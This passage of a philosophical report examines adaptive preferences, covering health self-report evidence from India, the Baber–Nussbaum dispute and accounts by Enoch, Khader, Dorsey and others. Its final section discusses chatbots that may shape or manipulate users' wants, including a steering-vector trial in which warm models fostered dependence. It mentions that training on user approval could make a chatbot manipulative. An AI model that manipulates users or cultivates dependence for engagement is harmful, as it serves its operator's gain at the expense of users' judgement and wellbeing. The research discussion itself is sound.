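Sen's best-known evidence is about health. In *Health* (2002), an editorial for the British Medical Journal, he compares Kerala, the Indian state with the highest literacy and a life expectancy of about 74, with Bihar, where people die younger and schools and medical facilities are very poor. When asked whether they have been ill, Keralans report far more illness than people in any other state, while people in Bihar are among those who report the least. Americans report even higher rates of illness than Keralans, disease by disease. Taken at face value, these answers would make Bihar the healthiest of the three places and the United States the sickest.

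Sen's explanation is that people with schooling and access to doctors are better at recognising illness, while people who have grown up surrounded by disease may think treatable symptoms are normal. He makes an exception for sensations, since it makes no sense to tell someone who feels no pain that they are in pain.

The comparison is rough because the printed editorial charts life expectancy in the mid-1990s beside Indian illness reports from the mid-1970s and American ones from the mid-1980s. But the Indian pattern has lasted. In *Morbidity in India since 1944*, Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017) reviewed national surveys from 1953 to 2014 and found that people in Kerala consistently reported far more illness than the national average, while people in Bihar reported far less.

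Sen had earlier made a similar point with a 1944 health survey of Singur, in West Bengal, in which widows reported much less ill health than widowers. If the widows were no healthier, they may have come to expect less, or they may have been less willing to complain to an interviewer. We cannot tell which from their answers alone.

Comparing individuals is a more direct test. If hardship makes people overlook illness, poor and uneducated people should report less of it than their better-off neighbours. In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) found the opposite in three nationally representative Indian surveys conducted between 1995 and 2004. Compared with the most educated people, those with no schooling had about 2.5 times the odds of reporting that they had been sick in the past 15 days, and about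 1.5 times the odds of reporting sickness in the past year. Srinivasan and colleagues also found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness in the 2014 survey.

However, Srinivasan and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of Kerala alone, in which the people who spent the most were 41% more likely to report illness than those who spent the least. The researcher suspected that easier access to health care accounted for some of the difference. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* also describes Indian surveys in which wealthy people reported more illness.

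Still, Sen could be right about states even if poor people report more illness than rich people do. Here is an invented example with two states. In the first, people notice only a quarter of their illnesses, and in the second they notice nine tenths:

| | Actually ill | Report illness |
|---|---|---|
| First state, poor | 40% | 10% |
| First state, rich | 20% | 5% |
| Second state, poor | 20% | 18% |
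| Second state, rich | 10% | 9% |

The first state has twice as much illness and reports much less of it, as Sen says of Bihar. Within each state, poor people report twice as much illness as rich people, and Subramanian and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. Their result counts against the claim that poor people fail to notice they are worse off than their neighbours, but it does not rule out the claim that a whole community can set its standards too low. Chen and Mahal (2010) offer some support for this second claim in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*. They compared older people's ratings of their own health with more objective signs of disability and illness, and found that the region women lived in significantly affected how they perceived their health.

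In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared what people said about hypertension and lung disease with diagnostic tests on the same people, and found that the self-reports substantially understated both diseases. This supports Sen's warning about relying on what people say. But hypertension often has no symptoms, so a person can miss it without having adapted to anything.

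All of this health evidence is limited because it is almost entirely about people's beliefs about their bodies rather than what they want. A man who does not know that his lungs are damaged may want to be healthy as much as anyone else, and would ask for treatment if a doctor told him about the damage.

There is less evidence about wants themselves. Robeyns, in the LibreTexts chapter, describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in that year. Burchardt found that, among sixteen-year-olds who had the opportunity to stay in full-time education, past deprivation and inequality strongly influenced whether they took it. Their aspirations also varied with their social and economic background. This is closer to what Sen and Nussbaum had in mind, because deprivation affected the choice even when the opportunity existed. However, a teenager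 from a poor family might want an education as much as a richer classmate does and still leave school because the family needs another wage.

Robeyns concludes that adaptation is real but that researchers should be careful not to see it everywhere. She quotes the development scholar David Clark, who thought in 2009 that the available evidence gave "only limited support" to the adaptation argument.

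### Baber's rival reading

Baber agrees that the women in Nussbaum's cases are badly off but denies that hardship has changed what they prefer. On her reading, most of them would always have preferred something better but did not think they could get it, so they made the best of what they had.

Baber's argument depends on a distinction between preferring something and desiring it. She thinks Elster and Nussbaum use "desire" to mean a felt state, such as a yearning or a craving. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, given enough information and time to think. Baber uses her own diet as an example. She has trained herself not to crave bread and cheese, even when she sees them in the supermarket. But she would go straight back to eating them if they stopped making her gain weight, so she still prefers them to vegetables and tofu.

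Baber thinks the fox is in the same position. It no longer yearns for the grapes, but it was disposed all along to jump for them if they came within reach.

She reconstructs Vasanti's preferences as a ranking, from best to worst:

1. A home and basic necessities, with no beatings
2. A home and basic necessities, with occasional beatings
3. No home or basic necessities, and no beatings

Vasanti believed the best option was unavailable because, by custom, her family would not take her back, so she chose the second over the third. When she found that her family would give her a home, she chose that. Her ranking did not have to change. Baber thinks many people in rich countries would rank the options the same way if they were honest with themselves.

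Jayamma's ranking explains how someone can be calm about a bad situation without preferring it. She would most like a better job, but if she has to keep her present one, she would rather not feel outraged every day. Since she has good reason to think a better job is out of reach, it is sensible of her not to dwell on it. An observer who sees only her calm might conclude that she has no objection to the job.

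If this is right, a theory on which people are better off when they get what they prefer can explain why these women are badly off. They are stuck with options that they themselves rank low. The theory also explains why, other things being equal, improving someone's life is better than helping them stop minding it. Desire theories have trouble explaining this, as they did with the contentment pill for Elster's villager.

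But Baber's defence does not justify the measures Sen was attacking. She means informed preferences, and she insists that people can be mistaken about what they prefer. An official who recorded how satisfied Jayamma was, or who inferred her preferences from her turning up at the kiln each morning, would still get the wrong answer.

Baber does accept that preferences sometimes change under pressure. Her example is a 1973 robbery in Stockholm, where robbers held several bank employees hostage in the vault. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the Swedish prime minister and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. She later said that her values and morals had changed. The hostages rejected help from officials and defended their captors even after being freed. Baber contrasts them with Nussbaum's women, who took better options once they believed those options were real.

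### What the evidence can decide

This contrast suggests a test in which an observer offers someone a better option and makes sure they believe it is real, without trying to persuade them of anything else. If they take it at once, Baber's reading is the simpler one. If they understand it and still turn it down, they may have adapted, or they may just want something the observer didn't expect.

Vasanti's case fits Baber's reading well, partly because Nussbaum reports that Vasanti thought being beaten was painful and bad, so she had not come to like it. Nussbaum can reply that Vasanti has since come to believe she has a right not to be beaten. Both could be correct, since Vasanti's preference ranking may have stayed the same while her idea of what she was owed changed. That change might explain why she now helps other women go to the police.

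The evidence from Andhra Pradesh does not show which of the two readings is right. Baber finds it absurd to suppose that the women would once have said they enjoyed malnutrition, and argues that they simply learned what was possible. That is plausible, but the government programme, as Nussbaum describes it, also promoted an idea of how people ought to live, so the women got information and persuasion together. A researcher could try to separate their effects by telling every village that a health visitor was available, and holding discussions in only some of them about what women are entitled to. If the women in both groups asked for the visitor equally often, that would favour Baber's reading.

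She also cites surveys about wife-beating. In 19 countries, a third or more of women agreed that it can be acceptable, and in Rwanda 96% said that it can be justified. These attitudes can shift quickly. Between 2003 and 2013, the share of women in Nigeria who said it was all right for a husband to beat his wife fell from 44% to 21%, and in Benin it fell from 39% to 10% over a similar period. Secondary education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting wife-beating.

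Baber suspects that many of the women who accepted wife-beating in surveys were describing local rules, not their own preferences. If so, the surveys reveal little about what the women preferred, and a fall in acceptance may only mean that the rules have changed. If the women did mean that wife-beating was right, education may have given them new information, as Baber thinks, or changed their values, and the percentages would look the same in both cases.

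Baber's definition of preference also has a problem. If a person's preference is whatever they would choose with all the relevant information, and learning about other moral codes counts as information, then nearly every successful attempt to change someone's mind counts as discovering what they wanted all along. Baber could say this about a woman who joins a feminist group and comes to resent her marriage, but a traditionalist could say it about a woman who leaves the group and goes back. To make the claim testable, Baber would need to say in advance which information is relevant.

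Burchardt's teenagers are some of the best evidence against Baber, because many were not eager to stay in education even though they could have. But the finding doesn't show how many of them believed that staying would benefit people like them, and Baber expects people to judge their chances by what has happened to others in their position. She would attribute their reluctance to pessimism, which she would often consider reasonable. To show that deprivation had changed what the teenagers wanted, a researcher would need to find some who expected to do well at school, could afford to stay, and still left because they had come to see education as not for them.

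Jayamma remains the hardest case to judge. Baber is confident that Jayamma would eagerly take a better job, while Nussbaum thinks Jayamma saw nothing wrong with the one she had. The kiln didn't promote women, so she never had the chance to show which of them was right.

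## What is wrong with an adaptive preference, if anything

Even if Nussbaum is right that Jayamma saw nothing wrong with her job at the kiln and really preferred it as it was, it is unclear what is wrong with her preference. It might be bad for her, or not really her own, or the product of a mistake. These faults have different consequences for premise 2 of the argument, the claim that such preferences lack some of the authority that preferences usually have. If the preference is bad for Jayamma, it is poor evidence of what is good for her, but she may still have every right to act on it. If it is not really her own, her right to act on it looks less secure.

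### Taking the best of bad options

In many of the standard examples, there may be nothing wrong with the preference. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*, a paper on how to define the term, describes a mother who marries off her ten-year-old daughter. The mother knows child marriage is harmful and doesn't think the marriage is good. But she cannot feed the girl, who will survive only if she marries a man with money. This is a forced trade-off, in which someone takes the best of a bad set of options. Many loving parents would rank the mother's options as she does.

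Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, distinguishes adaptive preferences from settling for the best available option by asking what the person prefers that option *to*. He imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she will never compose great music, so she studies philosophy. If she merely prefers philosophy to law, as she always did, her preferences haven't changed. She has an adaptive preference only if she now ranks philosophy above composing, and would choose it even if she could become a great composer.

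Pettigrew (2024) makes the same distinction in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, using the example of a gay man whose religious community abhors his sexuality. The man might prefer a relationship with a woman and a place in the community to a relationship with a man and exile. He is choosing between two packages, and he may still wish he could have a relationship with a man and stay in the community. His preference is adaptive only if he has come to prefer relationships with women whatever the community does.

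People can also become content without changing what they prefer. Enoch mentions research on people with colostomy bags, which the philosopher Peter Railton discusses. Those with permanent bags have greater subjective well-being than those with temporary ones, but they would still rather not have one. This fits Baber's view that a person can stop yearning for something and still prefer it.

The woman who asks how to stop annoying her husband may be making a forced trade-off. If he is dangerous when annoyed and she has nowhere else to go, keeping him calm tonight could be her most sensible choice. Enoch thinks that taking away someone's best remaining option, without changing what made it the best, wrongs them further. He also denies that such choices excuse the circumstances that force them. A woman may consent to becoming a man's third wife rather than stay unmarried in a community that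 stigmatises single women, but that doesn't mean she has consented to having only those two options.

In her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, the philosopher Serene Khader warns outsiders about mistakes of this kind. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one of her examples is a woman who risks HIV infection because refusing unprotected sex would anger her husband. An observer might conclude that she doesn't value her health, when she is accepting some risk of disease to keep her income and physical security. Khader also warns against mistaking an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one, an obvious risk with the deaf person who wants no information about implants.

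Philosophers disagree about whether forced trade-offs are a type of adaptive preference. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes this as the prevailing opinion but rejects it, partly because the two call for different kinds of help. The mother needs food for her daughter, not a change of mind about child marriage. The paper also warns of testimonial injustice, giving someone's word too little weight out of prejudice. The reviewer of Khader's book similarly asks why we should call a preference adaptive if the only problem is the conditions. Keeping the two apart seems right here, since a person who makes a forced trade-off still has both evidential authority and the authority to decide. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because people can ask for the same thing in the same words for either reason.

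### Whether the preference is the person's own

The philosopher Thomas Hill describes a Deferential Wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She seems entirely comfortable with this. Many feminist philosophers deny that she is autonomous, but *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Natalie Stoljar's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a good deal of disagreement about such cases.

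On procedural theories, people are autonomous if they reflect on their wants in the right way, whatever they end up wanting. In Harry Frankfurt's version, a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it. This works well for a wife who keeps deferring to her husband and hates herself for it. She disowns her preference for deferring, so it might not reflect what she really wants. Marilyn Friedman accepts that a woman could autonomously stay with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage, if those are what she really cares about. Friedman adds that people who choose under coercive conditions are less likely to choose what they really care about.

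Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, also relies on the person's own view, although he asks whether adaptive preferences are rational. He argues that many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes these from the bad ones. The teenager who gave up composing supports his argument. If she understands why she came to prefer philosophy and is glad that she did, it is hard to see what anyone else could object to. The worker who wants only low-paid jobs might instead admit, after some thought, that they have been underestimating themselves. Their own standards would then be enough to count the preference as bad.

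The problem with an adaptive preference is that whatever shaped it may also have shaped the person's opinion of it. Enoch describes a woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She wants to do this, is glad that she wants to, and has no conflicting desire. On Frankfurt's theory, she is fully autonomous because her desires are in harmony. Enoch thinks the harmony only shows how deeply she is oppressed.

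Paul Benson's milder example is an eighteen-year-old student who has many friends and does very well at college, but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, her make-up and her body. The philosopher John Christman would ask whether she resisted developing the desire for this look, or would have resisted had she paid attention to how it developed. Benson replies that she has absorbed the fashion industry's norms so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted even if she had been aware of what was happening.

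These examples are a serious problem for anyone who thinks a person's approval settles the matter. But it is risky to conclude that the hungry woman's approval counts for nothing. If she later started eating properly and was glad of it, her husband could dismiss that approval on the same grounds.

Substantive theories build values into the definition of autonomy instead of relying on approval. On the strongest versions, nobody can autonomously prefer to be subservient, so the Deferential Wife is not autonomous however happy she is. Such a theory might also imply that the novice nun's wish to obey is not autonomous, which is implausible if she chose the convent over a life she liked. Enoch adds a counterexample from the other direction, in which somebody wants something bad and other people use unjust means to make them want something good. The new preference has nothing wrong with its content,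 but it seems less the person's own than the old one.

Uma Narayan proposes a much less demanding standard, under which a choice is autonomous if the person is a normal adult with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody literally coerced them. She describes the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion at home and veil themselves in public. They say seclusion severely limits their education and mobility, but they also value the modesty and social standing that go with veiling. Narayan refuses to see women in their position as dupes.

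Narayan's standard does not explain what is wrong with the student's preference, but she is mainly concerned with limiting when the state may interfere with people's choices. Her standard is therefore better at explaining who has the authority to make a choice than whose values the choice expresses. Even if the student's taste comes from the fashion industry, she may still have every right to straighten her hair.

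### Preferences that injustice has shaped

Everyone gets many of their preferences from other people, so outside influence alone cannot make a preference less one's own. Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice against the person shaped it in the appropriate way. The fox's new preference passes this test, because nobody wronged the fox by growing grapes out of its reach. But suppose the fox had a right to some grapes that it could easily reach, and Aesop moved them higher for the sake of his story. If the fox then stopped wanting them, its preference would not be autonomous.

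The hungry woman is Enoch's strongest example. The society that taught her to eat less routinely violates her rights. He writes that when she acts on what it taught her, she is "more like a pawn in someone else's game" than the author of her own life.

The words "in the appropriate way" matter. Suppose a kidnapper locks someone in a room for years with a piano and not much else. The prisoner comes to love playing and keeps it up after release. The preference would not exist without the kidnapping, but Enoch thinks it is autonomous, because the injustice of the kidnapping was incidental to it. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so a preference is less autonomous if the injustice was more serious or played a larger part in forming it. He thinks people can make a preference shaped by injustice their own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and then endorsing it.

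Pettigrew doubts this account. He imagines a gay man in a severely homophobic society who has always preferred to solve his problems by himself. He cannot end the attacks and police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to love working with them, and would now rather defeat homophobia together than on his own. Oppression produced this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call it nonautonomous. Enoch could reply that the man has since made the preference his own, or that the injustice shaped it in an inappropriate way, as with the piano. Both replies are plausible. However, Enoch admits that he has no full account of what makes the causal route appropriate, and he often relies on our knowing a deviant one when we see it, which is not much help when people disagree.

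Pettigrew also worries that Enoch's account is circular. Suppose a society gives women roles that involve caring for others and men roles that reward self-interest. Women and men each come to want the roles they will get, and neither sex's preferences are extreme. To decide whether this society is unjust, we would want to know whether satisfying these preferences counts in its favour, or whether they are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's account, they are adaptive in the bad way only if the society is unjust. This is a real difficulty for the society Pettigrew describes, but much less of one for the hungry woman, since it is unjust to train her to starve herself for men who are overeating, whether or not she has come to prefer it.

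In the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), Pettigrew suggests looking at the mechanism by which unjust pressure changes what people want. He compares three people:

- One grew up in a family that punished any sign of selfishness. They came to want only what others want, because people with sincerely selfless preferences never slip up. They offer a visitor an ornament from their shelf.
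- Another grew up in a society where everything from novels to school lessons taught that only productive lives have value. They consent to surgery that might kill them, because without it they will become too ill to work.
- The third, Holt, never wanted children but had one to escape social penalties and a partner's pressure. Looking after the child, Holt comes to see games that once looked dull and repetitive as a way of forming a bond, and now wants another.

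Pettigrew thinks Holt's consent to a second child is fully effective, while the other two people's consent is not. Threats of punishment left the first person little room to decide what to want, and the second had no access to other ways of thinking. Holt, however, paid close attention to the thing itself and made up their own mind about it.

This is an improvement on asking only whether injustice was present. But forced attention is not always so benign. The hostages in the Stockholm bank vault had little to attend to except the robbers, and Kristin Ehnmark came out defending them. Pettigrew could say that fear influenced the hostages too, which seems right. Holt was also under threat, though, so an observer would need to know whether fear or attention did more to change Holt's mind.

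Enoch distinguishes *sovereignty*, having the last word on a matter, from *nonalienation*, living by one's own deep commitments. The hungry woman still has sovereignty over what she eats. But if an injustice gave her the preference, her choice does not express her own commitments in the way that makes autonomy valuable, and the usual reason to protect that choice weakens or even disappears. Enoch calls this conclusion dangerous and stresses that it gives nobody a reason to interfere. He adds that her sovereignty still matters, and that interventions often have drawbacks and are only partly successful. Since sovereignty is very close to what this report calls authority to decide, his argument weakens one reason for respecting that authority but does not show that she has lost it.

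Enoch makes another point that applies more directly to AI assistants, whose users normally ask for help and not just for non-interference. We often have reason to help a friend with a somewhat ill-conceived project, because helping lets the friend shape their own life. He thinks this reason is weaker if the friend has the project only because of an injustice they suffered. That is plausible, but having less reason to help someone is different from having a reason to refuse, and it certainly doesn't justify doing something else without telling them.

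### Conflict with basic flourishing

Khader thinks that debates about autonomy misidentify the problem. The hungry woman may be a capable agent who makes reasonable choices within narrow limits. What is wrong with her preference is that it is bad for her. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports, Khader's definition of an *inappropriately adaptive preference* has three parts:

1. The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
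2. It formed under conditions that do not favour basic flourishing.
3. We believe that the person might give it up after examining it and living under better conditions.

The hungry woman's preference probably satisfies all three. A well-fed politician on hunger strike satisfies only the first, and someone who came to love the one sport at a poor school satisfies only the second. Unlike Elster, Khader doesn't require that the preference formed unconsciously or that the person has come to think less of an option they can't have. She also avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances.

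Khader rejects procedural accounts of what is wrong with adaptive preferences as intuitively implausible, unsuitable for development work or morally objectionable. She rejects substantive accounts because they would encourage people to abandon their existing values. The reviewer replies that it may be wrong to tell people to abandon their culture, but that this does not show that the preferences they got from it are autonomous.

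The reviewer is right about the logic, but Khader has better evidence. She observes that people with these preferences usually want what is good for them in some respects but not in others. The woman who eats last might also hide money from her husband and argue with him about her daughter's schooling. If so, she plainly can run her own life, and it would be a mistake to treat one harmful preference as a sign that she can't.

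The third condition is the most questionable part of the definition. Imagine two sisters who grew up in the same house and both go hungry so that their husbands can eat. If they had enough food and thought it over, one would stop and the other would not. Under the definition, only the first has an inappropriately adaptive preference. The condition makes sense as a way to find out what each sister really values, because what people want under better conditions is usually better evidence of that than what they want under bad ones. It makes less sense as an account of what harms them, since both are equally malnourished.

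The condition also depends on what "we believe" about someone else, so a person confident in their own values, such as a missionary, could think nearly everyone meets it. Khader tries to limit this danger by keeping her idea of flourishing vague and minimal, and by having outsiders work out the details with the people concerned. She admits that people who really do not prefer to flourish are difficult cases for her theory.

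On Khader's account, an inappropriately adaptive preference is poor evidence of what is good for the person. But she does not think it shows a lack of autonomy, so her definition alone gives us no reason to doubt anyone's authority to decide.

### Dorsey's objection

Dorsey (2017), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the standard examples are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. The argument goes roughly like this:

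1. People adapt many of their preferences to the options they have, and most of the results are harmless.
2. So being adaptive is not enough to make a preference problematic.
3. If the standard examples are problematic, something else must explain why, such as harm, injustice or a false belief.
4. That other feature would be just as bad in a preference that had not adapted to anything.
5. So adaptation does not explain what is wrong with the standard examples.

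Dorsey takes no position on whether the standard examples are problematic. If he is right, anyone who worries about the hungry woman should ask whether she is ill, whether someone has wronged her and whether she knows how much food a person needs, and calling her preference adaptive adds nothing to the answers.

The step from 2 to 3 needs more argument. Striking a match is usually harmless, but it can help explain an explosion in a room full of gas. Similarly, adaptation might be a problem only in combination with something else.

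Still, several of the accounts are compatible with Dorsey's conclusion. Enoch's test applies to any preference that injustice has shaped, including one that came from propaganda and not from the person's options. Khader's account does not require the person to have downgraded an unavailable option. To answer Dorsey, someone needs to find a fault in the adaptation itself.

Eftekhari (2020), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, tries to explain why adaptive preferences are irrational. People usually judge options in particular respects, such as taste or cost, before reaching an overall judgement. Eftekhari calls these first judgements criterial, a term from the literature on practical reasoning. An option's unavailability can be a good reason to stop pursuing it, and so can properly affect the overall judgement, but it is no reason to change a criterial judgement. The fox can decide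 that the grapes it cannot reach are not worth any more jumping, but it makes a mistake if it decides, for the same reason, that they are not sweet.

Eftekhari extends this to how much weight people give each consideration. Suppose a buyer with a long commute cares more about a car's fuel efficiency than about elegant interior design. The efficient car is unavailable, so the buyer gets the elegant one. There is nothing wrong with buying it, but if the buyer now decides that interior design matters more than fuel efficiency, they have made a mistake, because their commute is still just as long.

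Enoch's diagnosis is similar. He compares adapting to believing that the number of stars is even because someone has offered you money to believe it. The money makes the belief worth having but is no evidence that it is true. In the same way, the pain of wanting something unattainable is a reason to stop wanting it, but it does not make the thing any less desirable. Enoch adds that adapting may still be a very good idea, and for some oppressed people an important way to survive. He also denies that this kind of irrationality makes a preference any less the person's own.

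Eftekhari's reply partly succeeds. It explains why some adaptive preferences are faulty and others are not by locating the fault in how the person responds to an option being unavailable. Dorsey could answer that the real mistake is letting an irrelevant fact change one's judgement, which people also do when someone flatters or bribes them. That would be true, but it is still useful to know that unavailability often has this effect.

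The bigger problem is that this mistake has little to do with the cases that worry people most. The car buyer makes it, and nobody minds. A woman who has eaten last since childhood may never have wanted anything else, so she may have had no earlier judgement to revise. Pettigrew's surgery patient doesn't make the mistake either, but reasons sensibly from a belief about the value of work that everyone around them seemed to share. Eftekhari has probably shown that adaptation can be a fault in itself, but Dorsey seems right that the worst examples are bad for other reasons.

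### Bad for the earlier self, good for the later one

In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2017) argues that the same adaptive preference can be both good and bad for the person who has it, depending on when we assess it. All the accounts above treat a preference as one or the other. Her argument relies on transformative experiences, such as Holt's experience of becoming a parent, which change what a person values so deeply that they become, in a sense, a different self.

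Here is an invented example. At seventeen, a girl wants to be an engineer, but the local engineering school admits only boys. She marries, raises four children, and at forty prefers her life to an engineer's. Suppose we could score how good different lives would be for her:

- Becoming an engineer at seventeen would have given her a life worth 9.
- Her actual life is worth 7.
- Leaving it at forty to train as an engineer would give her a life worth 4.

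Her preference at forty is good for her now, since the life she prefers suits the person she has become, but it was bad for her at seventeen, when she would have done better to become someone else. Terlazzo argues that both claims can be true on the most widely defended theories of well-being. However, the scores rest on an assumption that Elster's cardinal utilitarians also make, that one scale can measure lives with very different values.

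If Terlazzo is right, a preference can be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on another. The woman's contentment at forty is good evidence that she should not give up her present life, but poor evidence that the school was right to turn her away or that her daughter would be happy with the same life. A deaf adult who has built a life around sign language could be right that an implant would do little for them now, even if they would have benefited from one as a small child. A qualified worker of twenty-three who wants only low-paid jobs has much more to lose by settling than someone two years from retirement.

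### Which authority each account puts in doubt

Premise 2 is therefore easier to defend for evidential authority than for authority to decide. Doubts about someone's authority to decide rest mostly on the theories of autonomy, and even Enoch, who goes furthest in drawing practical conclusions from his theory, leaves the final decision to the hungry woman. The accounts also differ in how much an observer must know about a person to apply them.

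| Account | Authority lost | What an observer would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Forced trade-off | Neither | What the person's options really are, and what they would choose if they had better ones |
| Lost autonomy, procedural (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) | Evidential authority about what the person values, and possibly some authority to decide | Whether the person endorses the preference after reflection, or would have resisted how it developed |
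| Lost autonomy, substantive (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) | Possibly some authority to decide | What the person wants or how they regard themselves, and which values autonomy requires |
| Causation by injustice (Enoch) | Part of the basis for authority to decide, but not the last word | Whether an injustice against this person shaped the preference, how serious it was, how large a part it played, and whether the person has since made the preference their own |
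| Conflict with basic flourishing (Khader) | Evidential authority only | What basic flourishing requires, the conditions under which the preference formed, and whether the person might give it up under better ones |
| Error in reasoning (Eftekhari) | Evidential authority only | The person's earlier and later reasons, and whether anything changed except that an option was unavailable |
| Failure by the person's own appraisal (Bruckner) | Evidential authority only | What the person thinks of the preference |

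## Wants formed by habit, manipulation and use of AI

Unlike Jayamma or Elster's villager, the lonely man who wants help declining invitations is giving up something available to him, since people keep asking him out. If something is wrong with his want, the idea that he has lowered his hopes to match his options doesn't fully explain it. He may have got used to spending his evenings with the chatbot or become dependent on it, or a company that profits from those evenings may have shaped what he wants.

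### Habituation, dependence and manipulation

*Habituation* happens when people respond less and less to something because they encounter it often. Someone who moves next to a railway line soon stops noticing the trains. The deprived people Sen describes had partly habituated to hardship, but people with plenty of options also habituate, for example to a new car. Repetition can also create a want. Someone who has had coffee at eleven for years will want it at that time, even if they barely taste it any more.

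*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) explains *dependence* by distinguishing liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out or continue). The two normally rise and fall together, but in dependence, wanting outlasts liking. A gambler, for example, can want to play more and more while enjoying it less and feeling no calmer. This is almost the opposite of adaptation to deprivation, in which the fox stops wanting the grapes and feels calmer.

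In *manipulation*, another party changes what a person wants by bypassing their judgement, and gains from the change. A piano teacher also gains when a pupil comes to love the piano, but a good teacher brings this about by letting the pupil hear and play music, which doesn't bypass the pupil's judgement. Deprivation needs no such party, since a drought can lower a whole village's hopes without benefiting anyone. Elster doubted that rulers could shape people's wants on purpose, but companies have a better tool than most rulers had. They can try two versions of a chatbot on different users and keep whichever version brings more of them back.

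It is less clear whether manipulation requires a plan. As Tappin (2026) explains in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the European Union's AI Act prohibits "manipulative or deceptive techniques" that lead people to make decisions they otherwise wouldn't have made, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The prohibition applies even if nobody intended the harm. That seems sensible for AI, since training on users' approval could make a chatbot manipulative without anyone designing it to be.

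### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Kirk and colleagues ran two trials with a total of 3,534 UK adults to find out whether using AI changes what people want from it. In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one session with a chatbot and answered more questions about a month later.

Every chatbot was a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers made it warmer or colder with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it processed a conversation. When they added the vector, the model joked, professed feelings, claimed to have had its own experiences and tried to build a relationship, whereas subtracting it made the model formal and stopped this behavior. Unlike an ordinary instruction to be friendly, the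 vector kept working even when a user asked the model to change its manner.

The researchers randomly assigned people to five settings, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). They also randomised whether people discussed their personal lives or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones in the longer trial. Scores run from 0 to 100, except in the last two rows, which use standard deviations (SD).

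| Outcome | Warm models compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the model | +7.4 points |
| How likeable they found it | +5.4 points |
| How helpful they found it | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling connected to the model and understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 points |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 points |
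| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

The averages don't show that the gap in engagement narrowed over time. In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because the warm models had become slightly less engaging and the cold ones slightly more. If both trends continued in a straight line, which nobody tested, the gap would disappear after about twelve more sessions. People's sadness at the end of each week rose by 1.9 points a week across all the models, and faster with the warm ones.

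This could be harmless, since excitement also fades in good marriages while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues reply that people in healthy relationships get something in return for their attachment. Their participants felt less understood by the chatbot over the weeks, and the decline was faster with warm models. People were in a slightly better mood right after talking to a warm model than to a cold one, but this difference shrank over the month, and warm models did not lead to better health by the end.

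The researchers then looked at individual participants. Liking and wanting both rose for 45% of them and both fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which is the pattern of dependence. Talking to a warm model instead of a cold one put about one additional person in 23 into this last group. Discussing personal matters with a warm model, instead of politics with a cold one, added about one person in 11 to it. The researchers sorted people by the direction of each trend, so the group could include people whose enjoyment had fallen only slightly.

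The measure of wanting is also weak, because it was a single question about sadness. The rise came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Some may have been sad that the study itself was ending, since they were paid to take part and 93% said they had enjoyed it. Because of the payment, the trial also can't show how many people would have kept talking to the chatbot on their own initiative. The finding about future companionship is stronger, because it concerns what people expected to do after the study. That effect seems to require repeated use, since a single conversation with a warm model had no significant effect on these intentions a month later.

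Kirk and colleagues recruited people to match the UK population by age, gender and race, and did not select them for loneliness, so most of them probably had enough company. This suggests that people can come to want AI companionship even when they are not adapting to deprivation. But the sample also makes the trial a poor guide to what happens to very lonely people, who might benefit more from a warm chatbot or find it much harder to give up.

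"No discernible benefit" mostly means no benefit compared with a colder chatbot. The evidence about chatbots in general is weaker. People who discussed personal matters for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as people in the other trial, who had talked to a chatbot only once. People who discussed politics did slightly better. But the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so something else about the groups might explain the difference.

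### Whether people who like a chatbot are better off

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 people who finished, neither loneliness nor social health differed significantly between the groups.

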